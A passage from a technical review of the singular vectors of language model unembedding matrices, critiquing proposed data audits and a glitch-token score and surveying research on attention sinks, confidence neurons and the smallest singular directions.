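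The quickest check is to print the tokens at the other end of Gemma's vector 0. If they include the comma, "the" and "of", the vector mostly orders tokens by frequency. Another check is to give the model a page of correctly transcribed eighteenth-century text and measure the probability of "itſelf" at a point where it is the next word. A model trained on a lot of such text should give the word a high probability.

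Two features of Gemma-2-2B complicate any reading of its matrix as a record of training text. Google trained it by distillation, in which a small model learns to match the probabilities of a larger one, called the teacher. The loss for a context is

−Σ_x P_T(x) log P_S(x),

where P_T and P_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the small model assign to token x. With plain gradient descent, the row of every token then changes by η (P_T(x) − P_S(x)) h. A token that never follows any context in the text can still receive an upward pull if the teacher considers it possible. The matrix therefore reflects the teacher's predictions, and through them the teacher's own training text.

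The other complication is that Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B each use one matrix for both input and output. According to the Qwen Team, the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters tie their embeddings, while those with 7 billion or more do not. The old spellings may therefore have similar rows because of their role as inputs rather than as outputs.

### What the singular values add

Miyashita also compares how quickly the singular values fall, describing a graduated hierarchy in GPT-OSS-120B, steps in Gemma-2-2B, and a sharp division into two tiers in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Of the three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B has the leading value furthest above the second.

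The leading singular vector is more dominant in Gemma than in GPT-OSS. In Gemma, σ_0² is about three times the sum of the next 19 squared singular values, while in GPT-OSS it is a little over half the corresponding sum. The two models differ less after σ_0. In both, each value from σ_2 to σ_19 is at least 80% of the one before it, so the only large drop among Gemma's first 20 values is from σ_0 to σ_1.

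Miyashita did not centre the matrices, so that first drop may largely reflect the length of the average row. Centring them would show how much of the drop remains. The absolute values, 409.66 against 21.76, do not measure how strongly the two models distinguish between tokens, because the size of the logits also depends on the normalisation gain, which the analysis leaves out.

Miyashita connects the steps in Gemma's spectrum with how easily people can control the model's output. In the abstract, Miyashita writes that the steps may contribute to high controllability, and in the conclusion that they confer it. The limitations section, however, describes the relation between these vectors and the model's behaviour as an open empirical question. Establishing this link would require measuring controllability in many models with different spectra.

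Three models are also too few to separate the possible causes. GPT-OSS-120B has 117 billion parameters and separate input and output matrices, while the other two are far smaller and use one matrix for both. All three also differ in vocabulary, training method and amount of training text. Miyashita attributes the differences in the lists and spectra to how each company selected its data, but any of these differences could be responsible. Miyashita also says that the findings need testing on more models.

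### Before and after instruction tuning

Developers first train a base model on large amounts of text and then tune it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Miyashita compared the token lists before and after tuning. In Gemma, they were virtually the same. In Qwen, some vectors' lists changed from symbols to words from several languages, which Miyashita describes as remapping. Both versions of Qwen had lists that Miyashita considered ethically problematic, with similar cluster scores.

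The explanation in the paper combines two results. Reinforcement learning has been found to change only 5–30% of a model's parameters. And by the Davis–Kahan theorem, a small change to a matrix can turn a singular vector only slightly if its singular value is well separated from the others. Roughly,

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / gap,

where θ is the angle by which the vector turns, ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of the change, and the gap is the distance to the nearest other singular value.

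For Gemma's vector 0, the gap is 302.5, so a change with a largest singular value of 1 could turn it by at most about 0.2 degrees. Vectors 11 and 12 have singular values of 39.01 and 38.86, a gap of only 0.15. The same change is too large for the theorem to limit how far they turn, so they could mix completely. The theorem therefore explains why leading vectors survive and suggests what may have happened to Qwen's remapped ones: two vectors with similar singular values may have traded places or mixed, while the plane they span stayed the same.

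A sign flip would also look like remapping. Suppose a vector has symbols at one end and multilingual words at the other. The software could return it with one sign for the base model and the opposite sign for the tuned model. Printing only one end would then show symbols for one model and multilingual words for the other, even though the two vectors differed only in sign.

Dot products between the two sets of left singular vectors would distinguish these cases. A value close to −1 for a matching pair means a sign flip. Four values such as 0.7, 0.7, −0.7 and 0.7 between two old and two new vectors mean the pair has rotated. If a new vector has only small dot products with all the leading old vectors, its direction was not among them.

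The argument from reinforcement learning also leaves out the fine-tuning that came before it, and a change to few parameters can still be large. Qwen Team fine-tuned the models for two passes over more than a million examples, then applied two rounds of reinforcement learning. The learning rate during fine-tuning was low, falling from 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁷, which may better explain why the lists barely changed.

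Comparing the rows directly gives more detail. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, did this after users noticed that its M2 models could describe the singer Ma Jiaqi but not produce the token "嘉祺" (Jiaqi) in his name. That token had occurred in fewer than five fine-tuning examples. Between each row of the unembedding matrix before fine-tuning and the same row after it, the average cosine similarity was 0.98, but 9,805 tokens, or 4.9% of the vocabulary, were below 0.95, and the lowest was 0.33. Japanese was affected most, with 29.7% of its tokens below 0.95. The input embeddings had hardly changed.

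Before fine-tuning, the nearest rows to "嘉祺" were mostly other Chinese names. Afterwards, they included markers for tool calls and strings of noise. Some of the largest changes in the vocabulary were to Chinese spam phrases, including advertisements for unofficial game servers and abortion clinics. The model had learned these phrases from web text and did not encounter them in fine-tuning.

To test whether missing tokens had caused the drift, MiniMax added about 500 artificial conversations that asked the model to repeat shuffled lists of tokens, so that each token appeared as a target at least 20 times. The average cosine then rose to 0.9992, and no token's cosine was below 0.97. On one Japanese prompt, the share of answers containing Russian characters fell from 47% to 1%. The models also produced "嘉祺" again when a prompt called for it.

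Fine-tuning can therefore change what a model is able to output by altering a few thousand rows, while most of the matrix stays nearly the same. Comparing 20 tokens from each of 30 vectors could easily miss this. The experiment used MiniMax models, whose input and output rows changed separately, which is impossible in a tied model like Qwen2.5-1.5B. But it still shows that similar token lists before and after tuning are weak evidence of similar outputs.

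The same goes for the problematic lists. A token has a row in W whether or not the model ever uses it, and a model that moderates comments has to recognise insults. Tuning can make an offensive word unlikely by changing the hidden states that lead to it, without changing its row. Miyashita's comparison shows that the lists remain in the matrix after tuning, but it does not test whether the tuned model is more likely to produce the words.

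### The withheld Qwen lists

Miyashita did not publish the problematic lists from Qwen2.5-1.5B, or any other detailed token table for that model, but offers them to researchers on request. The paper states only that several vectors contain vocabulary unsuitable for publication, that their tokens come from unrelated subjects, and that their cluster scores are below 0.20. It reports no such lists in GPT-OSS-120B or Gemma-2-2B. Anyone can run the code on the public weights to see the lists, but readers cannot judge from the paper how many of the 20 tokens in a list are objectionable or whether those tokens share a theme.

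In GPT-OSS, 12 of the first 20 lists score below 0.20, including the one with pizzas and tacos, so the low scores are not in themselves a warning sign.

Miyashita argues that because the vectors rank high and have substantial singular values, the words in their lists must have been frequent in the training text and often used together. The singular values do not support this inference. Each σ_i² is a sum of contributions from all 151,936 rows of the matrix, and the tokens at the top of a list account for very little of it. If each of the top 20 entries is five times the typical size, together they contribute 20 × 25 / 151,936, or 0.3%, of σ_i², and tokens outside the list contribute the rest.

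Low cluster scores also make it less likely that the words were used together, because tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar rows, which would raise the score. A list with a score below 0.20 contains tokens that are far along one direction but otherwise have little in common. The objectionable words may just be a few entries in a mixed list.

Their presence in the vocabulary does show that they were common in the text used to build the tokenizer. But Qwen2.5's developers reused an existing tokenizer and describe selecting the training text differently. They used earlier Qwen models to score documents for quality, and reduced the share of e-commerce, social media and entertainment pages, which often contain repetitive or machine-generated text. Elsewhere in the paper, Miyashita uses this difference between tokenizer text and training text to explain glitch tokens, and it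 applies here as well.

The paper lists four possible causes for problematic vocabulary:

- The developer deliberately included or kept the text.
- The developer knew about it but did not make its removal a priority.
- The text got in unnoticed because checks or filters were inadequate.
- People in different cultures or jurisdictions disagree about whether the vocabulary is harmful.

Miyashita does not say which cause applies to Qwen, but argues that the answer matters for governance, since deliberate inclusion would raise questions of legal liability and an oversight would mean that better tools are needed. The first three causes are possible only if the training text contained a lot of objectionable material. Other possible causes are an inherited vocabulary and ordinary uses of the words in news reports, court records, medical pages or lists made for filtering comments. A token list gives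 no context, so readers cannot tell from it whether a word was used as an insult or appeared in an article about insults.

### The proposal for audits before release

Miyashita calls on developers to apply the method to base models before any further tuning, and on standards bodies and regulators to consider it as a basis for rules on auditing training data. The main argument for the method is that it takes minutes and requires no prompts or access to the training text. Miyashita presents it as a complement to existing safety tests, and points out that no international rules currently require developers to disclose what a model was trained on, so an outside check that works from the weights would fill a gap.

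Reading the first 30 lists, however, checks very little of the vocabulary for unwanted tokens. Thirty lists of 20 tokens contain at most 600 different tokens, about 0.3% of the GPT-OSS vocabulary and 0.2% of Gemma's, and repeated tokens lower these shares. The 30 directions are about 1% of those in either model. GPT-OSS had no problematic lists by Miyashita's standards, but a separate glitch-token score in the same paper found a dense group of Chinese gambling and lottery spam in the model's vocabulary that the first 30 lists did not reveal.

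Reading the whole vocabulary is feasible. Miyashita cites a Japanese practitioner's estimate that one person can read about 100,000 tokens in half a day, at ten tokens per second, and calls this the most reliable method at present. The proposed use of the SVD is to suggest which tokens a reviewer should read first. A low cluster score would be one reason to prioritize a list, but that rule would flag more than half of the first 20 lists in GPT-OSS. Searching the vocabulary for known offensive words would be simpler and cover every entry.

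A rule on training data would need evidence that the lists can identify that data. Researchers could test this directly on models such as Pythia, whose training text is public, by counting how often the tokens in each list occur in that text and checking whether high-ranking lists with high scores contain common or rare tokens. They could also train two small models with the same tokenizer and settings, adding a collection of old books to the training text of only one, and compare the lists. If old spellings ranked at the top in the model trained without the books, an auditor relying on the lists would wrongly conclude that its training data included such books.

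## Finding undertrained tokens from the singular vectors

Miyashita also uses the singular vectors to look for undertrained tokens, which are vocabulary entries that hardly occurred in training. Some of these are glitch tokens, which cause a model to repeat, spell or explain a string wrongly. Miyashita's score combines all the singular vectors into one number per token. The score picks out many suspicious entries, but it mostly measures the length of a token's row, which can be computed without an SVD.

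### How a vocabulary entry can miss training

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens into a new one. If the tokenizer's text contains a busy web forum or thousands of spam pages, a username or a gambling slogan can become a single token. That token stays in the vocabulary even if the developer later leaves those pages out of the training text. This may have happened with GPT-OSS-120B, which uses GPT-4o's vocabulary, since OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card reports that the company filtered harmful content out of the training text.

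Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, give the example of "rastructure" in Qwen3.8-27B. The tokenizer forms this piece while building "Infrastructure" and then merges it into the longer token, so the fragment rarely appears as its own token during training.

Other entries, such as reserved and padding tokens, cannot occur in ordinary text. Thirteen of the 256 single-byte tokens stand for values that never appear in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding of text. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* compared the input rows of the non-ASCII bytes in four recent models. In each model, exactly these 13 had rows far shorter than those of ordinary tokens.

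In a model with separate input and output matrices, a token's input row changes only when the token occurs in the text, except for weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. The output rows of unused tokens still change through the update that all incorrect tokens share, and these rows can become nearly identical. In MiniCPM5-2B, 478 reserved tokens have input rows of zero and share one output row of length 0.385.

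When a user types a string that contains an undertrained token, the model receives an input row that it has barely learned to interpret. Tang and colleagues found good evidence that the problem is usually the token, not the string. In ten models, which they left unchanged, they replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string. This repaired 85% of the glitch tokens on average.

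### SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) came across glitch tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3 while grouping token embeddings by similarity. The same odd strings kept turning up near the centres of unrelated groups. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023) explains that these strings were also among the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. Many of them made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt at settings that should have produced the same answer each time.

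One of the strings, " SolidGoldMagikarp", was the name of a Reddit user. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces others, such as "quickShipAvailable" and "catentry", to the software behind shopping websites.

### The Weighted Projection Score

Miyashita defines the Weighted Projection Score of token t as

WPS(t) = Σ_k σ_k |u_k[t]|,

where the sum runs over all d singular vectors. Tokens that score more than two standard deviations below the vocabulary's mean count as candidates.

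| Model | Mean score | Cutoff | Cutoff as share of mean | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.95 | 4.07 | 41% | 9,819 (4.88%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.58 | 43.93 | 75% | 5,543 (2.17%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.23 | 18.62 | 64% | 5,885 (3.87%) |

A cutoff of this kind returns candidates from almost any vocabulary. If the scores followed a normal distribution, 2.28% would fall below it, so Gemma's 2.17% does not indicate a problem. The larger shares in the other two models suggest an unusual group of low scores. Such a group also increases the standard deviation, which lowers the cutoff and can cause it to miss milder cases.

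In GPT-OSS-120B, reserved entries that print as blanks have the lowest scores, about 0.63. Tokens scoring about 0.87 include Chinese gambling spam that did not appear in the first 30 token lists, full-width Japanese characters, and "植物百科通" (roughly "plant encyclopaedia guide"), a glitch token that East Asian users already knew. Finding this known glitch token is encouraging but weak evidence that the score works, since about one token in 20 falls below the cutoff anyway. Miyashita does not report how many other known glitch tokens fall above or below the cutoff.

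Gemma's lowest-scoring tokens are mostly single ASCII characters, control characters and entries that print as the replacement character "�". Miyashita considers them redundant entries more than true glitch tokens. Some of those that print as "�" are probably single-byte tokens, because a byte that forms only part of a character prints this way. Miyashita does not mention the old spellings at the top of Gemma's token lists, but they could be among the 5,543 candidates.

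In Qwen2.5-1.5B, many tokens have almost exactly the same minimum score, about 3.01. They include Arabic diacritics, Hebrew sequences and the Thai words for "that", "have" and "all". These Thai words are so common that they almost certainly appeared in the Thai text in the training data, but the tokenizer may split them at their vowel marks before it can form the whole token. An easy test is to encode each string and check whether the result is the original token.

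### What the score measures

Miyashita reads a low score as a sign that a token's row points in directions with small singular values. But the singular values cancel. Since σ_k u_k[t] = w_t · v_k,

WPS(t) = Σ_k |w_t · v_k|.

The right singular vectors form a complete set of perpendicular axes for the space of hidden states. The score therefore rotates the row onto these axes and adds up the absolute values of its coordinates. Rotation does not change the row's length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. It follows that

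‖w_t‖ ≤ WPS(t) ≤ √d ‖w_t‖.

The score equals the lower limit if the row lies along a single singular vector, and the upper limit if all its coordinates are equally large.

Take two rows with coordinates (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) along v_0 and v_1. Both have length 1, but the first scores 1 and the second 1.42. The row (0, 1) also scores 1, even if σ_1 is a hundredth of σ_0. A low score thus reveals nothing about whether a row points along strong or weak directions. (If σ_0 and σ_1 are equal, the axes themselves are arbitrary. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the first row into the second and raises its score, although W has not changed.)

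When rows have thousands of coordinates, most of their scores fall in a much narrower range than the limits allow. A row in a random direction scores close to 0.8√d times its length. Rows in GPT-OSS-120B have 2,880 coordinates, so this factor is about 43, and it typically varies by only half a percent. Real rows vary more because they tend to have larger components along the leading singular vectors. Still, one row will score far below another of the same length only if much of it lies along a few singular vectors.

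That exception could help find undertrained tokens. Suppose every row in a model with 1,536 coordinates has a component of 1 along v_0. A trained token also has an individual part of length 1 in a random direction, while an undertrained token has only the shared component. The trained and undertrained tokens then have lengths of 1.41 and 1, but scores of about 32 and 1. The scores differ much more because the individual part adds more than 1,500 small terms to the score, while the shared component adds only one.

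Centring the rows, by subtracting the average row from each, gives the same separation without an SVD. If few tokens are undertrained, their centred rows have a length near 0, and those of trained tokens have a length near 1. Miyashita did not compare the score's ranking with rankings by row length before and after centring, which would be a fair test of the score.

Rows that point in different directions can have the same score, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do, so the nearly equal scores in Qwen do not prove Miyashita's suggestion that the rows point the same way. The cosines between the rows would show whether they do.

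### Row length and known unused tokens

Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* searches for undertrained tokens with two signals from the weights: the length of a token's input row, and the cosine between its output row and the output rows of tokens known to be unused. The cosine can reveal a shared direction whatever the row's length. Subtracting the average row or removing the first principal component gave no consistent improvement, so the advantage in the example above may be small in practice.

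Their software then checks the candidates by running the model. *From Where Words Come* (2026), a study of tokenizers for program code, used it on models trained with three reserved tokens that never occurred in the training text. The software took the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and prompted each model to repeat each of those tokens. The researchers counted a token as undertrained if the model gave less than 1% probability to repeating it.

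Land and Bartolo also compared their signals with token counts for OLMo, whose training text is public. Token counts are a more direct measure of undertraining than a model's behaviour, but they can be obtained only for models with open training data.

Row length can be misleading if it comes from the wrong matrix. In Qwen3.8-27B, *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* found a rank correlation of 0.68 between token frequency and the length of the input row, while the length of the output row hardly tracks frequency. Among the non-ASCII byte tokens of MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, too, only the length of the input row tracked frequency. Among the same kind of tokens in Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5-2B, more frequent tokens tended to have longer output rows but shorter input rows. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's small model trained with Adam, rarer tokens have longer output rows, so searching for short output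 rows would turn up more frequent tokens instead.

The two matrices of GPT-OSS also give different results. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) found about 936 tokens with input rows of length near 2, including reserved entries and some single bytes. These tokens probably never occurred in training. Chinese gambling and adult-website phrases had input rows of length around 200, longer than most ordinary tokens' rows. Finke asked gpt-oss-120b four times to translate each of about 50 Chinese tokens with long input rows, and it failed every time on about half of them. A search for short input rows would have missed these tokens. Miyashita's score, which uses the output matrix, ranks phrases of the same kind near the bottom.

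### Detectors that run the model

Other detectors look for the effects of a glitch token inside the model or in its output. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) analysed 7,895 glitch tokens and found that they tend to cluster in the embedding space. The paper's detector, GlitchHunter, looks for these clusters, then queries the model about the tokens in them. Its precision (the share of reported tokens that were real glitch tokens) reached 99.44%, and its recall (the share of all glitch tokens that it found) averaged 63.20%.

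Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, found that glitch tokens produce unusual attention patterns and unusual values in the middle layers. They label a small sample of tokens by testing the model, then train a classifier to recognise the same signs in the rest of the vocabulary. *GlitchMiner* (2024) instead uses gradients to search for tokens that make the model's output especially uncertain. It doesn't assume that glitch tokens have a particular kind of row, but it requires running the model many times.

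Unlike the other three methods, Miyashita's score has not been tested against tokens that a model demonstrably mishandled. Miyashita suggests measuring its precision and recall on the labelled sets from Li et al. and Zhang et al.

The result of such a test would depend on what counts as a glitch token. Tang and colleagues asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Each model failed at least one task on between 11.86% and 19.50% of its tokens. Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one task on 29,451 tokens, but failed the repetition task on only 16,884. If a model fails on 12% of its vocabulary, a cutoff that returns 4% of the vocabulary can find at most a third of those failures.

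Failure on these tasks is also an imperfect sign of undertraining. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B have the same 128,256 tokens, yet 22,026 failed in the smaller model and 15,878 in the larger one. A common word can fail because the model is bad at counting letters, and a reserved token with an untrained row may never cause trouble because no user's text can produce it. A score meant to find undertrained tokens is therefore better checked against training counts, and a score meant to find glitch tokens against behavioural tests.

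## The smallest singular directions in Llama 2, GPT-2 and later models

The smallest singular directions of an unembedding matrix are the right singular vectors with the smallest singular values. A step in the hidden state along one of them hardly changes the logits, and token lists usually come from the singular vectors with the largest singular values instead. Still, Llama 2 needs the smallest directions to control its attention, GPT-2 uses them to adjust its confidence, and a 2026 study of ten other models found that they also affect the choice between likely next tokens.

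### Attention sinks in Llama 2

Cancedda started from the idea that a model might store information about the whole text along the smallest directions, where it would not disturb the next-token prediction. To test this, Cancedda divided the right singular vectors of Llama 2's unembedding matrix into 20 equal bands, from the largest singular values to the smallest, and built filters that keep some bands and remove the rest. If the columns of V_B are the vectors to keep, the filtered hidden state is

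V_B V_Bᵀ h.

Cancedda applied these filters at one layer at a time and measured the prediction loss on 405 English prompts from the web. In the 13-billion-parameter model, filtering the output of the layer 3 MLP greatly increased the loss, which stayed high until the filter let through the last 5% of directions.

The reason is the attention sink. A head's attention weights always add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend to some token. In Llama 2, most of this attention goes to the special token that starts every text. The MLP in layer 3 adds a very long vector to this token's hidden state, almost entirely along the smallest singular directions. This vector attracts the unneeded attention and remains until the last few layers erase it.

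Cancedda confirmed this by swapping the filtered part of each hidden state with the same part from another prompt. The first token has the same hidden state in every prompt, so the swap changed only the hidden states of later tokens. The last 5% of directions then had no unusual effect on the loss, but they did have one when Cancedda filtered only the first token.

Removing the 25% of directions just above the bottom band after layer 12, while keeping the band itself, raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. Given a prompt about watching grizzly bears in Alaska, the model produced fragments such as "the GS, the E, the S" when a filter blocked some of the smallest directions, but a coherent paragraph about the bears when a filter preserved the sink.

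An attention head determines how much to attend to each token by comparing a query vector with that token's key vector. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that the keys of sink tokens typically lie in a space of only one or two dimensions, away from the other keys, so a head can easily direct its queries towards them.

Attention sinks explain why the smallest directions matter in the middle of the network, but not whether they matter in the last hidden state, which feeds directly into W. Xu points out a hint in Cancedda's results that they do. Even after the final layers, removing the bottom band raised the loss more than removing the same number of random directions.

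### Confidence neurons in GPT-2

A few neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 have unusually large output weights but hardly change the logits relative to one another. Training penalises large weights, so these weights probably serve some purpose. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) traced the neurons' effect to the final normalisation.

In GPT-2 small, W has 768 singular values, which drop to nearly zero around the 755th. The neurons write almost exclusively along the dozen or so directions after the drop. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions an effective null space, because W maps them to almost zero. Writing there makes the hidden state longer without changing the logits directly. The normalisation then divides the whole state by a larger scale, which shrinks the part that affects the logits. All differences between logits shrink by the same factor,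 so the probabilities become more even but keep their order.

The four-token model shows the effect if we add a third coordinate, which W ignores, to its hidden states. RMSNorm, with a gain of 1, turns the state (3, 1, 0) into (1.64, 0.55, 0). Fire and flame then have a probability of 0.37 each, and ice and snow 0.13 each. If a neuron adds 5 to the third coordinate, the normalised state is (0.88, 0.29, 1.46). Fire and flame are still more likely, but their probabilities fall to 0.32 each, while those of ice and snow rise to 0.18 each.

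To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it held fixed. Fixing the scale removed a large part of the effect for six of the suspected confidence neurons but made hardly any difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. According to Xu, about 80% of the confidence neurons' effect passes through the scale in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B but only about 40% in Pythia, so these neurons also affect the output in other ways.

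Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the mechanism by replacing the varying scale in GPT-2's normalisation with a fixed number and fine-tuning the models to adapt. In the resulting GPT-2 medium, switching off the three strongest confidence neurons no longer changed the loss. The model was also more confident than the original. The average entropy of its predictions, which measures how widely they spread over the vocabulary, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Ordinary fine-tuning had already weakened these neurons, so the missing normalisation does not explain the entire change.

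One role of these neurons seems to be lowering a model's confidence that a repeated sequence will continue. Stolfo and colleagues found this effect, although *INTRYGUE* (2026) notes that the evidence came from exact repetitions in controlled settings. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) used prompts that contradict what a model learned in training, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, answered "English", but it answered "Japanese" when the researchers switched off 12 of these neurons.

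Such switches were rare. Among answers that had followed the model's own knowledge, 0.4% changed to the answer in the prompt, compared with 0.2% when the researchers turned off random neurons instead. Among answers that had matched neither source, the figures were 2.5% and 0.3%. Confidence neurons in Llama-3-8B had smaller output weights than other neurons, so looking for large weights is not a reliable way to find them.

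Models also adjust their confidence before the last layer. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) applied the logit lens to Phi-2 as it answered multiple-choice humanities questions. Accuracy levelled off around layer 26. The gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from layer 25 to 28, then narrowed up to layer 31.

### "Semantic" and "reasoning" subspaces

Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HARP*, divided the space of hidden states into a semantic subspace, containing the directions with the largest 95% of singular values, and a reasoning subspace, containing the remaining 5%. In their view, the last hidden state contains both what the model is about to express and the reasoning that led to it, and because W passes on only the first, the part it discards must be the reasoning.

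They used the discarded part to detect hallucinations, meaning answers that contradict the facts. They trained a small network on labelled examples to predict whether an answer was wrong from each token's component in the reasoning subspace. On trivia questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 92.9%, compared with 76.3% for the best earlier method and 50% for guessing. The comparison is somewhat uneven because some of the earlier methods, such as measuring the model's own uncertainty, need no labelled answers.

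On a second set of questions, the detector scored 89.4% with the smallest singular directions and 59.5% with a random selection of singular vectors. The smallest directions therefore carry information about whether an answer is correct. The experiments do not establish that this information is "reasoning", because they do not test whether the subspace holds intermediate steps of an argument. It might hold confidence signals, which GPT-2 is known to write there and which would also help identify wrong answers.

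Hu and colleagues also report that when they remove the reasoning subspace, the tokens that a model generates stay at or near the top of its ranking. If this were generally true, the smallest directions would have little direct influence on the next token.

### Logit distance and prediction change

Xu tested this influence in ten models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Xu ran each model on 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens, took the hidden state after the last token, and divided the singular directions into 20 bands, as Cancedda had done, but with W centred. The bottom band contains 26 directions in the smallest model and 205 in the largest.

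To measure what a band contributes, Xu replaced the hidden state's component in that band with its average over 512 of the documents. This removes whatever was particular to the document in that band and leaves all other components unchanged. Xu then took measurements on the remaining 1,024 documents. For comparison, Xu made the same replacement in eight random subspaces with as many dimensions as the band. Hidden states vary more along the smallest directions than along most others, so replacing the band's component often changed the hidden state more than a random replacement did. Xu therefore rescaled each random change to the length of the band's change.

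Two quantities describe the effect of a change. Let δℓ_t be the change in the centred logit of token t, p_t its probability before the change and p′_t its probability afterwards. The logit distance is

D = Σ_t (δℓ_t)²,

and the prediction change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities,

K = Σ_t p_t ln(p_t / p′_t).

For small changes, K is close to F, which is half the variance of the δℓ_t when each token counts in proportion to its probability. D and F can both be written as sums over pairs of tokens:

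D = (1/N) Σ_{s<t} (δℓ_s − δℓ_t)²

2F = Σ_{s<t} p_s p_t (δℓ_s − δℓ_t)²

The two sums differ only in their weights. D weights every pair of tokens equally, and almost every pair includes a token that has no chance of coming next. F gives weight to a pair only if both tokens are likely.

Xu's example is the sentence "She poured the milk into the", after which a model might give "cup" and "glass" a probability of 0.5 each. Suppose a change raises the logit of "cup" by ε and lowers that of "glass" by ε. Then D = 2ε² and F = ε²/2. With ε = 1, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12. If the same change affects two tokens with a probability of one in a million each, D is still 2, but F is about 0.000001 and the prediction barely changes. D weights all tokens equally, so in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, "cup" and "glass" together have 1/25,000 of the weight in D, but they have all of the weight in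 F when their probabilities are 0.5 each.

Singular values measure the first kind of effect. A unit step along v_i has a logit distance D of σ_i², so ranking directions by singular value gives the same order as ranking them by D.

### What the bottom band does

In all ten models, changes in the bottom band moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, with D 0.09 to 0.29 times as large. Yet they changed the predictions and increased the loss several times as much as the random changes did. In Qwen3-8B, for example, K was 3.5 times as large. Bottom-band changes altered the most probable token in 25–48% of documents, depending on the model, compared with 10–29% for the random changes.

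The figure for Qwen3-8B understates the effect. A few coordinates in the Qwen3 models have a normalisation gain close to zero, which creates directions that W maps almost to zero. In Qwen3-8B, these directions account for 43% of the change's squared length. Without them, K rises from 3.5 to 7.7 times the random value.

Xu kept the normalisation scale fixed in these measurements, so the mechanism of the confidence neurons cannot explain the result. The bottom band therefore also affects the prediction directly, through W. The result held when Xu let the scale change as it normally does when the model runs.

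Xu then computed F/D for every band and divided it by the same ratio for random changes. Across most of the spectrum, the result stayed within about a factor of two of 1. It rose steeply over the last few bands and was highest in the bottom one, at 12 to 38 in one set of measurements. Dividing by D does not produce this rise automatically. For a step along a single direction v_i, the singular value cancels:

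F/D = ½ Var_p(u_i).

The ratio depends only on how much the entries of u_i differ among the likely tokens. If likely tokens had similar entries in the bottom band, the ratio would be as low there as elsewhere.

The top band still matters a great deal. In nine of the ten models, replacing its component raised the loss at least as much as replacing that of the bottom band. In those nine, the loss rose by 0.96–1.75 nats for the top band and 0.17–1.23 nats for the bottom band. (A nat is the unit of loss computed with natural logarithms.) In Llama-3.1-8B, the bottom band had the larger effect, 0.79 nats against 0.60. The top band has a large effect because it moves the logits so far. The bottom band's effect is large relative to how little it moves them.

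### The two leading candidates

The bottom band matters because likely tokens differ along it more than the vocabulary as a whole does. Xu measured this with the rows w_1 and w_2 of the two most probable tokens. The share of their difference that lies in a band is

‖P(w_1 − w_2)‖² / ‖w_1 − w_2‖²,

where P keeps only the component in that band. For a difference in a random direction, the expected share is 5%. For two tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, the bottom band's share is below that. For the two leading candidates, it is several times 5%. In measurements at earlier positions in web text and in instruction-tuned models, it was between 18% and 28%.

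Most of this is due to token frequency. If two tokens are drawn in proportion to how often the model predicts them, the share of their difference in the bottom band is 7 to 11 times as large as for two tokens drawn uniformly. For the actual leading candidates, the share is 1.3 to 1.6 times as large as for the frequency-weighted pairs. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding, in work on text embeddings, that the smallest singular directions strongly affect the logits of frequent tokens.

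Common words can differ a lot along a direction with a small singular value. For example, a vocabulary might have 50,000 tokens, of which 500 are common. Along one direction, the common tokens have components of 1 or −1 and all others 0.1 or −0.1. The squares add up to 995, so the singular value is about 32. Along another direction, every token has a component of 0.5 or −0.5, which gives a singular value of about 112. The second direction ranks far higher, but two common words at opposite ends are twice as far apart along the first.

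Between 85% and 99% of the bottom band's excess in K over random changes involved the two leading candidate tokens. Part of this excess came from probability shifting between the two tokens, and a usually larger part came from probability shifting between the pair and the rest of the vocabulary. When Xu raised the softmax temperature to make the predictions more even, the excess disappeared, as the pair formula predicts. At a temperature of 8, K was 0.09 to 0.30 times the random value, almost the same as the ratio for D.

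Xu also replaced a document's bottom-band component with that of a second document, whose most probable token was the first document's second most probable. In nine of the ten models, this raised the odds of that token over the first document's top token more than random replacements did. The result for Qwen3-8B was inconclusive.

Xu suggests that this pattern may come from the growing gaps between possible and impossible tokens that Zhao, Behnia and colleagues described. If these gaps fill the top of the spectrum, the finer choices among possible tokens would end up at the bottom. The evidence supports the claim about the bottom, but the top band did not consistently specialise in separating likely tokens from unlikely ones. Xu also did not follow any model through training.

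### Uneven effects and other limits

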